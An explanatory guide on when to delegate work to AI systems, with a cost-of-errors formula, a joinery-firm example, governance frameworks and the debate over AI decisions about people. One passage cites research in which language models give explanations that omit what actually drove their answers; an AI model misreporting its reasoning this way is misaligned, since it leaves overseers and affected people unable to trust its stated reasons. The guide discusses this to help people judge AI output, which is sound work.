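# Using AI tools safely in important tasks: what to delegate, how to check it, and how to avoid irreversible dependence

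## What it means to hand a task to an AI system

Delegating to AI means giving an AI system a task without doing or checking every step yourself. Firms, hospitals and public offices now delegate bookkeeping, medical notes, contract edits, database work and parts of decisions about people. Mistakes in this work can lose money or deprive someone of treatment or a job, and a wrong figure can stay in the files for years before anyone notices it.

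Surveys show that AI use at work is spreading, but their estimates of how many people use it differ widely. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a survey in which 45.2% of employed US adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% six months earlier. In the same survey, AI use accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports another US study, in which 28% of employees used AI at least weekly. LSE and Protiviti's *AI at work* (2026) found that 74% of 3,001 professional employees worldwide used AI, compared with 29% in 2024. Much of the gap between surveys probably comes from whom they asked and whether they counted any use or only regular use.

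### Language models and agents

A language model is an AI system that generates text by predicting what comes next. Developers train one by running huge amounts of text through a neural network, which is a web of simple calculating units, and adjusting the strength of the connections when its predictions are wrong. Further training rewards outputs that human raters prefer or that a program can verify, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. To write a response, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It usually selects the token at random, weighted by these probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The model can't look up facts unless someone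 has connected it to a search engine or a database.

This way of working leads to invented output, called hallucination. Bengio and colleagues list documented cases, including nonexistent court precedents and a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that the airline did not offer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages. In initial training, a model will produce some false statements wherever it cannot distinguish them from facts. Later, most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. If a test gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 marks on average. Human raters also encourage guessing because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).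 Bengio and colleagues report that hallucinations have become rarer and that no known method removes them entirely.

An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act, for example to change files, send messages or run commands. It is usually a language model running in a loop. The model produces an instruction for a tool, known as a "tool call". Ordinary software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next instruction.

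Agents have become much more capable in the past year. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites a METR estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. By May 2026, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks no longer gave reliable measurements above 16 hours. Programmers have adopted agents fastest. In a later study of its coding agent, Anthropic reports that the share of projects with agent activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Completing long tasks half the time is a remarkable research result, but it is too unreliable to be useful in work such as bookkeeping.

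### Four uses, and where an error lands

Suppose a joinery firm has billed a customer €2,400. The payment is ten days late, and the firm's owner turns to an AI system.

She might begin by asking the AI system whether the firm may charge interest, and at what rate. A wrong answer has no effect until she acts on it. If she checks the contract or the relevant law first, she loses only a few minutes.

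She might instead ask for a draft of a polite reminder to the customer. The draft gives the amount due as €4,200. Again, nothing has happened yet, and she can quickly check the figure against the invoice next to her. Answering and drafting are probably what most office workers mean by using AI. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing. Many users rework what they get. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude and found that users took its output unchanged in 21% of the conversations with the lowest stakes and in 13% of those with the highest.

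Editing an existing file carries a different risk, because the system can change parts it wasn't asked to touch. The owner uploads the spreadsheet of all 300 open invoices and asks the system to mark one overdue. The file comes back with the right row marked, but 200 rows further down, another customer's balance has changed from €1,950 to €1,590. This is silent corruption, a change that makes a record wrong without any visible sign of failure. She checks the row she asked about, finds it correct and saves the file. The spreadsheet is the firm's authoritative record of what each customer owes, so the next statement and the year-end accounts will carry the wrong balance unless she kept an older copy and compares the two.

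Finally, she might let an agent act in other systems, with access to the accounts and email so that it can look for overdue invoices each morning and send reminders. Suppose a customer paid last week but typed the wrong reference. The agent finds no matching payment and sends a demand for €2,400 plus interest, and the customer is the first person to see the error. Handling money is a weak point for agents generally. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in simulated customer-service work across all the models tested.

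Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between tasks where a person approves the output before it takes effect and tasks where the output is the final action. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working alone. Editing an existing file doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the owner can review the file afterward, but the damage is in places she has no reason to check. Shao and colleagues found that the AI system did the work with little or no human input in 53.3% of conversations about converting document formats and 42.9% of those about creating spreadsheets. They describe errors in such tasks as easy to catch and correct, which seems right for a new spreadsheet but doubtful for one that a firm already relies on.

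The same product can serve all four uses, and the user's habits can move a task from one to another. When an owner pastes the reminder into an email without reading it, the task changes from drafting to acting. People are prone to this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it.

### Why the failures are unfamiliar

AI systems don't fail in the ways managers have learned to expect from software and people. Ordinary software normally does the same thing when given the same input, so once someone finds a fault, they can reproduce and fix it. People vary more, but they often hesitate or ask for help when a task is beyond their ability, and colleagues learn who is good at what.

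AI systems' wrong output reads as well as their correct output. An invented payment date appears in the same tidy sentence as a real one, so a reader can't judge accuracy from the prose. Asking the system how sure it is helps less than one might hope. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their own confidence after each task. In recent models, the ratings match the overall success rate much better than they used to, meaning that tasks rated at 80% succeed about 80% of the time. But the ability to pick out which particular tasks went wrong has generally improved on customer-service tasks and not noticeably on a broader set that involves web browsing and files. For open-ended work, an agent's stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to which outputs a person can skip checking.

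The same request can also give different results. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. They scored each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. The average score across tasks was low for every model, including the newest. Rewording a request without changing its meaning, say from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", also changed success rates for many models.

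Results can vary even with the randomness turned off. *M-GATE* (2026) explains that tiny differences in how computer chips order and round their arithmetic can tip the choice between two nearly equal tokens, and one changed token can change the rest of the answer. A good average can hide this variation. When *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) gave GPT-5 the same job three times, the success rate stayed close to 96% in each run, but the number of valid results changed between runs for 10 of the 43 items. The evidence from Rabanser and colleagues covers fewer than 200 tasks and one software set-up for each of the two task sets, so the exact scores will not transfer to a particular office, but the practical lesson will. One successful trial is weak evidence, so anyone testing a tool should repeat the same request several times and also reword it.

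An AI system's skill in one domain does not carry over to another as a person's would. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops, on which three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well on programming, solved 3.5%. Newer models may well have narrowed that gap. The spread is smaller within ordinary business work, where average scores in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) ranged from 70.9% on identifying business opportunities to near-perfect on bounded mathematical analysis.

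Uneven abilities are a bigger problem because users struggle to predict where a model will fail. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) collected people's guesses about where a model would succeed, given what they had already seen it do. It found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the tasks people choose to give it, because they misjudge what it can do. The models in that study are old, but nothing suggests that people have changed how they make these guesses. A tool's skill at writing letters is not evidence that it can reconcile a bank statement, so the only useful test is on the task in question.

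Lastly, one system repeats its error across many users. A bookkeeper who misunderstands a tax rule misapplies it for her own clients, but a model with the same fault can misapply it for every firm that uses it. Researchers call this reliance on shared systems algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker individually yet leave everyone worse off than independent, noisier judgements would.

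Changing supplier gives only partial protection. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three companies' models on 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. Overlapping training data is a likely cause, but some answers may have leaked into that data, which makes the figure harder to interpret. The models do miss different things, since taking the best of three models' answers to each question in the business benchmark raised the score 4.5 points above the leading model alone. A second model will therefore catch some of the first one's errors, but a firm should not count its agreement as an independent opinion.

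### Three properties of a task

Neither the quality of the prose nor the tool's record on other work shows whether an output is right, so the decision to delegate has to start from the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on delegation. Three matter most in deciding what to hand over: how bad an error would be, whether it could be undone, and whether the output can be checked with little effort.

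The seriousness of an error depends on who it affects as well as how much money is involved. A wrong €360 entry in the joinery firm's ledger is a nuisance, but a similar mistake in a medicine dose could harm someone who never chose to use the tool.

A reversible action is one that can be undone completely, in time, and without more expense or effort than one can bear. The owner can apologise for a mistaken demand, but the customer has already read it. She can restore last month's ledger, but if the bank has already refused a loan because of the wrong balances, the repair comes too late. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) used the step from drafting to sending in an experiment on student trust, in which an agent wrote a message to a professor and sent it. Delegation itself can become hard to reverse once nobody in the firm remembers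 how to do the work, or once only one supplier's tool can read the records.

Some tasks take much less effort to check than to do. For example, comparing the amount in a reminder with the amount on the invoice takes seconds. But checking that a summary of a two-hour meeting left out nothing important means going through the whole meeting again, which takes up the time the summary was meant to save.

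People already use AI systems for serious work. Shao and colleagues used a language model to sort conversations by reversibility, impact and how visible the result would be to outsiders. Of the conversations that involved a task the model could assess, 56% were consequential or high-stakes, and in legal and financial guidance about 24% were in the highest tier. These percentages are rough, because the researchers had checked the model's use of each category by hand on only ten sample conversations.

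In Anthropic's study of agents, 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. These figures are only partly reassuring, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering and the study counted single calls, many of which may belong to one job.

Two of the three properties depend partly on how the user sets up the work. If the joinery firm's agent saves its payment reminders as drafts and has no permission to send them, the owner can check each one against the bank statement before sending it, and if one is wrong, she only has to delete it.

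## How to decide whether to delegate a task

Delegating a task saves a little on every job and loses money on the few that go wrong. To weigh the two, estimate the average cost of a job, errors included, first with a person doing it and then with an AI system doing it. Delegation is cheaper when

C_h + p_h·L > C_a + C_v + p_a·(1 − d)·L

The left side is the cost of human work and the right side is the cost of delegated work.

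- C_h is the cost of having a person do the task.
- C_a is the cost of having the AI system do it, including the time spent writing the request.
- C_v is the cost of checking the AI system's output.
- p_h and p_a are the error rates, meaning the shares of jobs that the person and the AI system get wrong.
- d is the detection rate, the share of the AI system's errors that the check catches.
- L is the average loss from one uncaught error.

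The product p_a·(1 − d) is the residual error rate, the share of outputs that are still wrong after all checks.

### A worked example

Suppose the joinery firm wants an AI system to prepare its price quotations. All the figures are invented. Each quotation an employee prepares costs €40 in staff time, and 1% contain a serious mistake. The AI system costs €2 per quotation and gets 5% wrong. Checking each one costs €8 and catches 60% of the errors, so 2% of the quotations are still wrong. The table gives the average cost per quotation in euros.

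| Loss from an uncaught error (L) | By hand | AI, unchecked | AI, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41 | 7 | 12 |
| 500 | 45 | 27 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 152 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 140 | 502 | 210 |

For a set of shelves, where a mistake costs €500, delegating the quotation and checking it is much cheaper than preparing it by hand (€20 against €45). For a hotel refit, where a mistake costs €10,000, it is more expensive (€210 against €140). The two methods cost the same when a mistake costs €3,000, because delegation saves €30 per quotation but lets through one more error in every hundred quotations.

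The detection rate matters most when losses are large. If the check caught 80% of errors, the error rate after checking would fall to the employee's 1%, and delegation would be cheaper whatever a mistake cost. If the AI system got 10% wrong instead of 5%, the break-even would drop to €1,000.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse a similar model that also counts the cost of redoing work when the check finds an error. In the joinery example, this adds €1.20 per quotation, and the redone quotations can be wrong too, so the break-even falls to about €2,800. They also show that a slight change in how well someone checks can make them switch abruptly between working by hand, delegating with checks and delegating without them.

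Their main concern is that the person who checks the work rarely bears the whole loss from a mistake. Suppose a mistake costs the joinery firm €2,000 but costs the employee only the equivalent of €200 in trouble with her boss. Checking cuts the firm's average cost from €102 to €50. But the employee does slightly better by skipping the check, with an average cost of €12 instead of €14, even if she understands the risks perfectly. An employer should therefore set aside paid time for checking and record that it happened. In the model, rewarding checks that the employer can observe makes checked delegation more common.

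### What an undo option changes

An undo option lowers L, because an error that someone reverses in time costs only the repair. Suppose the firm can withdraw a quotation until it orders the timber, at a cost of €200 in time and goodwill. If the person ordering timber notices nine out of ten wrong quotations, the average loss from a wrong quotation on the hotel refit falls from €10,000 to €1,180 (nine-tenths of €200 plus one-tenth of €10,000). Delegation is now cheaper, at about €34 per quotation against €52 by hand.

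But being able to undo an error only helps if someone notices it. If the person ordering timber spots half of the wrong quotations, the average loss is €5,100 and working by hand is once again cheaper. With these figures, she has to catch about 71% of them before delegation saves money. For the same reason, an older copy of the ledger does little on its own to protect against silent corruption.

### Where the formula fails

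Firms don't know the error rates for their own tasks at the start, and a short trial is weaker evidence than it seems. A system that gets 6% of jobs wrong will complete 50 in a row without an error about one time in 20. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, a firm needs about 300 jobs without an error, all of the kind it plans to delegate. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, warn that estimates of AI risk are extremely uncertain and that organisations have incentives to underestimate the risk. It is therefore worth repeating the calculation with an error rate two or three times as high as the trial suggested. If the answer changes, the firm doesn't yet know enough to rely on that answer.

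Averages are also misleading when a single loss could be ruinous. Suppose delegation saves €50 per job but carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a €400,000 loss that would close the firm. The average loss is only €40 per job, so the formula favours delegation. But over 1,000 jobs, the firm would save €50,000 and run about a one-in-ten risk of closing. Caetano and colleagues suggest asking what the worst harm is that one person could conceivably suffer from a single use of the system, however unlikely, and then from repeated use. It makes sense to ask this before doing any arithmetic, especially when the harm would fall on someone outside the firm.

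One error can also affect many cases at once. If the AI system works from last year's timber prices, every quotation will be too low, and a way of undoing the mistake that works for one customer may be useless when the firm has to call 200. The Australian government made this kind of mistake in 2015 with Robodebt, a scheme that automated the recovery of welfare overpayments. The software compared tax records with welfare records and assumed that people had earned their income evenly over the year, which was often untrue. Staff had previously gathered further evidence before deciding that someone owed money, but the new system raised a debt against anyone who didn't answer its letter. As Caetano and colleagues recount, the government eventually agreed to repay more than A$750 million and cancel more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts. Robodebt used a fixed rule rather than a language model,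 but an AI agent that applies one wrong assumption to a whole customer list can do the same kind of damage. The best protection is to run a few cases first and compare them with the original documents, because a fault that affects every case will usually appear in the first few.

Finally, checking some tasks properly takes as much work as doing them. People then usually check less thoroughly, and d falls without anyone deciding that it should. Huang and colleagues give the example of a clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI help. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 44.7% right alone, the AI system got 36.8% right, and the clinician using the AI system got 39.5% right in about a third less time. Under their model's assumptions, checking took up over 90% of that shorter time but caught only about 9% of the AI system's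 errors. The sample is small and covers one person, and the researchers offer it as an illustration rather than a test of their theory, but it shows how checking can take up most of the working time and still leave the result worse than unaided work.

A task that is hard to check can sometimes be split into parts that are easier to check. Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating only work whose outcome someone can verify precisely, and splitting anything else until each part meets that test. A tax return is hard to check as a whole, but a spreadsheet can recompute the totals and a bookkeeper can review the few purchases that were hard to classify. For a short, simple task, though, delegating and checking can take more effort than the work is worth.

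### A threshold rule

If an error could do serious harm and any of these four problems applies, people should delegate the task only with a tested way to undo the result or a full independent check. This fixed rule is safer than relying on an average.

A tested undo is one that someone has carried out on realistic data, faster than the damage would have spread. It also needs a reliable way to notice the error, as the timber example shows. A full check covers every part of every output, not a sample. An independent check starts from the original sources, such as the bank statement or the signed contract, and doesn't rely on the AI system's account of what it did. A second AI model's agreement doesn't meet this standard, because models' errors overlap too much. If neither safeguard is available, a person should do the task and use the AI system only for help along the way.

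People also make irreversible mistakes, so refusing to delegate does harm if the AI system makes fewer of them. This is a good argument for delegating when someone has measured both error rates on the task, but hardly anyone can do that for rare disasters. Showing that an error happens less than once in 10,000 jobs takes about 30,000 jobs without one, which is more than most small firms will do in years. The rule is a judgement about how to act without that evidence, and it will sometimes prevent delegation that would have gone well.

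### How published frameworks compare

MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from a research centre that studies how companies use technology, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how much room the data leaves for more than one reasonable answer. Risk covers how much damage a wrong decision would do and how hard the decision would be to reverse. Where both are low, the centre advises companies to automate the decision and have a person watch for patterns. Where ambiguity is low but risk is high, it recommends automation within strict limits, with people handling exceptions. Where ambiguity is high but risk is low, as in generating ideas for an advertising campaign, people experiment with the AI system and choose what to keep. Where both are high, people lead and the AI system provides analysis.

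The grid is quick to use and works well as a first sort, but it leaves out how long checking takes. Copying 5,000 addresses from paper forms has a clear right answer, but checking them all by eye may take as long as typing them. The second category also allows more than the threshold rule does, because an agent can make a mistake within its limits without anyone catching it. One NZ, the telecoms company in the examples, dealt with this partly by deciding that it could never give a customer a wrong price and using that rule to work out which decisions needed a person. It also tries new agents on small groups of customers first. The grid is based on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies, so it shows what managers consider sensible, but not whether their choices reduced errors.

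Caetano and colleagues begin with an earlier question, whether to use AI at all. They treat three questions as critical: whether the organisation can measure how well the system meets its goal, whether it has defined what the system must not do, and whether it could detect unintended side effects. They also advise caution when conditions change fast or when someone must be able to explain the decision. Their report predates the current generation of AI systems and mostly concerns software that scores people, so its advice about having plenty of data matters less for a ready-made language model. The three critical questions are still useful. For example, a firm that can't detect unintended side effects can't know when to undo what the system has done.

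The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology authority, IMDA, is the most detailed official guidance on this decision. It separates factors that make an error worse from factors that make one more likely. An error is worse with factors such as access to sensitive data, permission to change records and actions that are hard to reverse. It is more likely with factors such as complicated tasks, freedom to choose the steps and exposure to outside systems.

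IMDA also describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious an error would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study doesn't include error rates. Dayos also seems to let the agent handle too much alone. It counts access requests as fully reversible, but if the agent gives the wrong person access, withdrawing it later won't recover any files that person has copied.

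All these frameworks judge a particular use rather than the AI system as a whole, and a theoretical result supports this approach. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) prove that being willing to delegate every decision that might arise requires near-perfect agreement with the system's beliefs and goals, while delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, a person who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain can benefit from letting an overcautious forecaster decide whether to take a bet on it. The forecaster will turn down some bets that are certain to win, but will never do worse than the person would by guessing. The proof assumes perfectly rational decision-makers, which neither people nor language models are. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues also point out that a more capable agent faces different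 decisions from the ones its user would have faced, so a firm should repeat its assessment whenever it gives an agent a new tool.

### Sorting actual tasks

The first question is whether the task needs an AI system, or needs doing at all. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, suggests that cutting low-value processes may be less risky than giving them to an agent. IMDA notes that ordinary software with fixed steps suits some tasks better. The next step is to consider the worst plausible error and apply the threshold rule. Only tasks that pass need the cost comparison. The joint guidance recommends beginning with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, as TechInformed reports. Whatever the result, someone in the organisation is still responsible for the work. Even Microsoft,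 which sells these products, tells users in *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool* that they remain responsible for what they delegate.

The list below applies these tests to tasks in an ordinary small organisation. Some tasks could be classified differently in an organisation with a different set-up, and the law may restrict automated decisions about people regardless of the results of these tests.

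| Decision | Task | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | Suggesting names for a product | A bad suggestion costs nothing, and a person picks the winner. |
| Delegate | Finding a clause in a long contract | Opening the page confirms the answer in seconds. A search for every such clause needs a fuller check. |
| Delegate | Labelling routine emails by topic | The messages stay in the inbox, and anyone can change a wrong label. |
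| Delegate with checks | Drafting payment reminders | The sender can compare the name and amount with the invoice before anything goes out. |
| Delegate with checks | Entering supplier invoices | The supplier's statement provides an independent total, and the bookkeeper can correct entries before closing the accounts. |
| Delegate with checks | Editing an existing spreadsheet | Software can compare every cell with a saved copy, including those that nobody asked to change. |
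| Delegate with checks | Drafting a medical note | The clinician can correct it straight after the visit, while the conversation is still fresh. |
| Assist only | Researching case law for a court filing | A lawyer can read every case the system cites but can't see which ones it missed. |
| Assist only | Comparing job applicants | A rejected applicant may never learn of an error, so nobody corrects it. |
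| Assist only | Deciding whether to close a branch | There is no agreed right answer to check against, and reopening is expensive. |
| Do not delegate | Approving a large payment to a new supplier | The money may be unrecoverable, and a phone call to confirm the details costs very little. |
| Do not delegate | Deleting records that have no tested backup | Nobody can restore them. |
| Do not delegate | Setting a medicine dose without a clinician's approval | The harm can be permanent and can occur before anyone notices the error. |

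## High-stakes decisions about people

Public bodies and companies use software to help decide who gets a treatment, a benefit, a job or a loan, whom the police stop, and how long a convicted person spends in prison. The cost comparison above works badly for these decisions because the organisation that saves money by delegating rarely suffers from the mistakes. An employer can calculate what it saves by letting software sort applications, but it won't have to pay for the damage to the career of someone it wrongly rejected.

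A deeper disagreement is whether accuracy should settle the matter at all. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) calls the two camps humanists and machinists. Humanists argue that AI systems are too opaque to give the kind of explanation such decisions require. Machinists reply that people have a right only to the better decision, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

### Why some decisions may have to stay with people

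Scott Robbins, a philosopher of technology, defends a version of the humanist view in *What machines shouldn't do* (2025). He argues that people should decide which outputs a machine may produce before they decide how to supervise it, and that evaluations should not be among those outputs. Most work on "meaningful human control", or control that a person can really exercise, starts with how to supervise the machine.

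Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, distinguishes descriptions from evaluations using the example of software that labels camera images. "Man" and "black bag" are descriptions. "Suspicious" and "dangerous" are what philosophers call thick evaluative terms, which combine a description with a judgement, while "bad" is a thin one, almost pure judgement. Robbins would let the software label someone as alone and loitering, but would leave a person to decide whether that is suspicious. If she decides badly, others can ask her what she saw and why it worried her.

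He gives four reasons for drawing the line there. First, nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates. Footage can show whether the man had a bag, but an accuracy score for "suspicious" only shows how often the software's output matched the labels people gave its training images. Second, machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. Third, they could gradually change people's values, for example if guards came to distrust whoever the software kept flagging. Fourth, people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI systems can't supply. Robbins's dissertation, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (2021), makes a similar point about any output that requires an explanation. The Delft university magazine Delta gives examples of the questions he has in mind, such as why the police shot a man or why an official is accusing someone of fraud.

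Language models will readily explain why they rejected an applicant, which seems to weaken the last reason, but the explanation is also generated text and may have little to do with what produced the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Newer models may do better. People also invent reasons after the fact, but a manager who does so can be questioned under oath or lose her job. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that this difference is fundamental because speakers must answer for what they assert, so a machine that can't bear responsibility can't give reasons.

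Another argument for keeping a human decision-maker applies even if every decision is correct. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that someone facing life in prison or refusal of a life-saving treatment deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what the decision means for their life and who tells them the outcome. She limits the claim to relationships that already carry duties, such as judge and defendant or doctor and patient. *Justice by Algorithm* argues that part of the value of a criminal sentence is that it condemns the crime, and that algorithms threaten this value even when they only advise.

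### The case for the better decision-maker

The evidence for using formulas to make predictions about people is older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas usually did at least as well. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in between a third and a half of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. One likely reason is that a formula gives each fact the same weight every time, whereas an expert may be tired or swayed by one vivid detail.

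In bail decisions, this kind of gap leads to people being jailed unnecessarily. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records from New York City to simulate releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, and estimated that the courts could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people before trial with no increase in crime. The result comes from a simulation, but if the true reduction is even half as large, insisting on unaided human judgement keeps many people in jail without reducing crime. In hiring, *Hiring Algorithms and Choice* describes an "interview puzzle": employers use interviews to predict who will do well, but a number of scholars doubt that interviews predict this well.

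In a 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to six written cases. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works. Graders marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. That comparison somewhat favours the model, because the researchers had written its prompt carefully, and someone had already examined the patients and summarised what mattered.

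Adding a person doesn't necessarily improve a good AI system. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat that standard when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. Decision tasks showed losses, while tasks such as writing showed gains.

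The machinists' case is strongest here. If the AI system is more accurate than the reviewer and she can't tell when it is wrong, her overrides add errors that harm patients or defendants.

All of this evidence comes from older AI systems, and newer ones are much better. Newer studies suggest that people have become better at using AI help, or that researchers have found better ways to offer it. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors cases about how to treat a patient. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone.

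*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Software checked the clinician's notes during the visit and flagged possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the software. Whether patients reported feeling better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, which supplied the model, helped run the study.

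Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an AI interviewer or a human one. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers and were 17% more likely to still be in the job a month after starting.

These 2025 results are good news for AI assistance, but they don't show that AI can make these decisions alone. In the clinics and the hiring trial, a person made every decision with better information. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) reports a recent failure in a test of five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on a brain scan. One model mistook a stroke caused by a blocked artery for a bleed, which needs fundamentally different treatment, and placed it on the wrong side. We can't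 estimate error rates from a single scan, but the mistake fits the uneven abilities described earlier.

### Where the positions part

Robbins's objection about measurement has little force against predictions that can be checked later, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Even so, good accuracy on past cases may prove less than it seems to. A lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it can't identify most of its wrongful rejections. Organisations also often predict a convenient substitute for what they care about. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. The software predicted costs quite well, but American hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick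 white patients, so it ranked Black patients as less needy. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A tool that tests well on one group of people can be unreliable on another. Toma and Yusupov take the example of software that detects pneumonia in 95% of patients who have it and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. Suppose a hospital uses it on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have pneumonia. It flags 190 of them and 80 healthy people, so 70% of its alarms are right. If a clinic uses the same software on 1,000 people of whom only 20 have pneumonia, it flags 19 of them and 98 healthy people, so only 16% of its alarms are right. Software also often becomes less accurate in a new place. Toma and Yusupov cite a review in which most radiology systems lost some accuracy at outside hospitals, and a case where software trained on patients of mixed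 ages failed on children's wrists because of their growth plates.

Statistics from a population can't give certainty about an individual, but neither can a doctor's judgement, which also rests on patients she has seen before. The practical difference is that a doctor may notice that a child can't be assessed as a small adult, while the software will produce its usual score unless someone has built in a warning.

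Accuracy also doesn't settle who should bear the remaining errors. Susienka gives the example of a bank that avoids bad loans by setting its software to reject anyone who looks slightly risky. This protects the bank but denies mortgages to some people who would have repaid. She also discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. It was more likely to wrongly mark Black defendants as high-risk and to miss white defendants who went on to reoffend. Its owner rejects many of the criticisms, and whether the program is fair depends largely on the definition of fairness. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't both indicate the same chance of reoffending in each group and make each kind of error equally often in both. More data won't remove this conflict between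 definitions of fairness, so someone has to choose one and defend the choice.

Even people who favour automated decisions can support contestability, the chance to challenge a decision and have it changed, because appeals expose errors that the organisation would otherwise miss. But people can only appeal effectively if they are given a specific reason to dispute. An applicant who is told only that they scored "71 out of 100" has no way to dispute it, whereas one who is told they have "no experience with payroll software" can produce a certificate.

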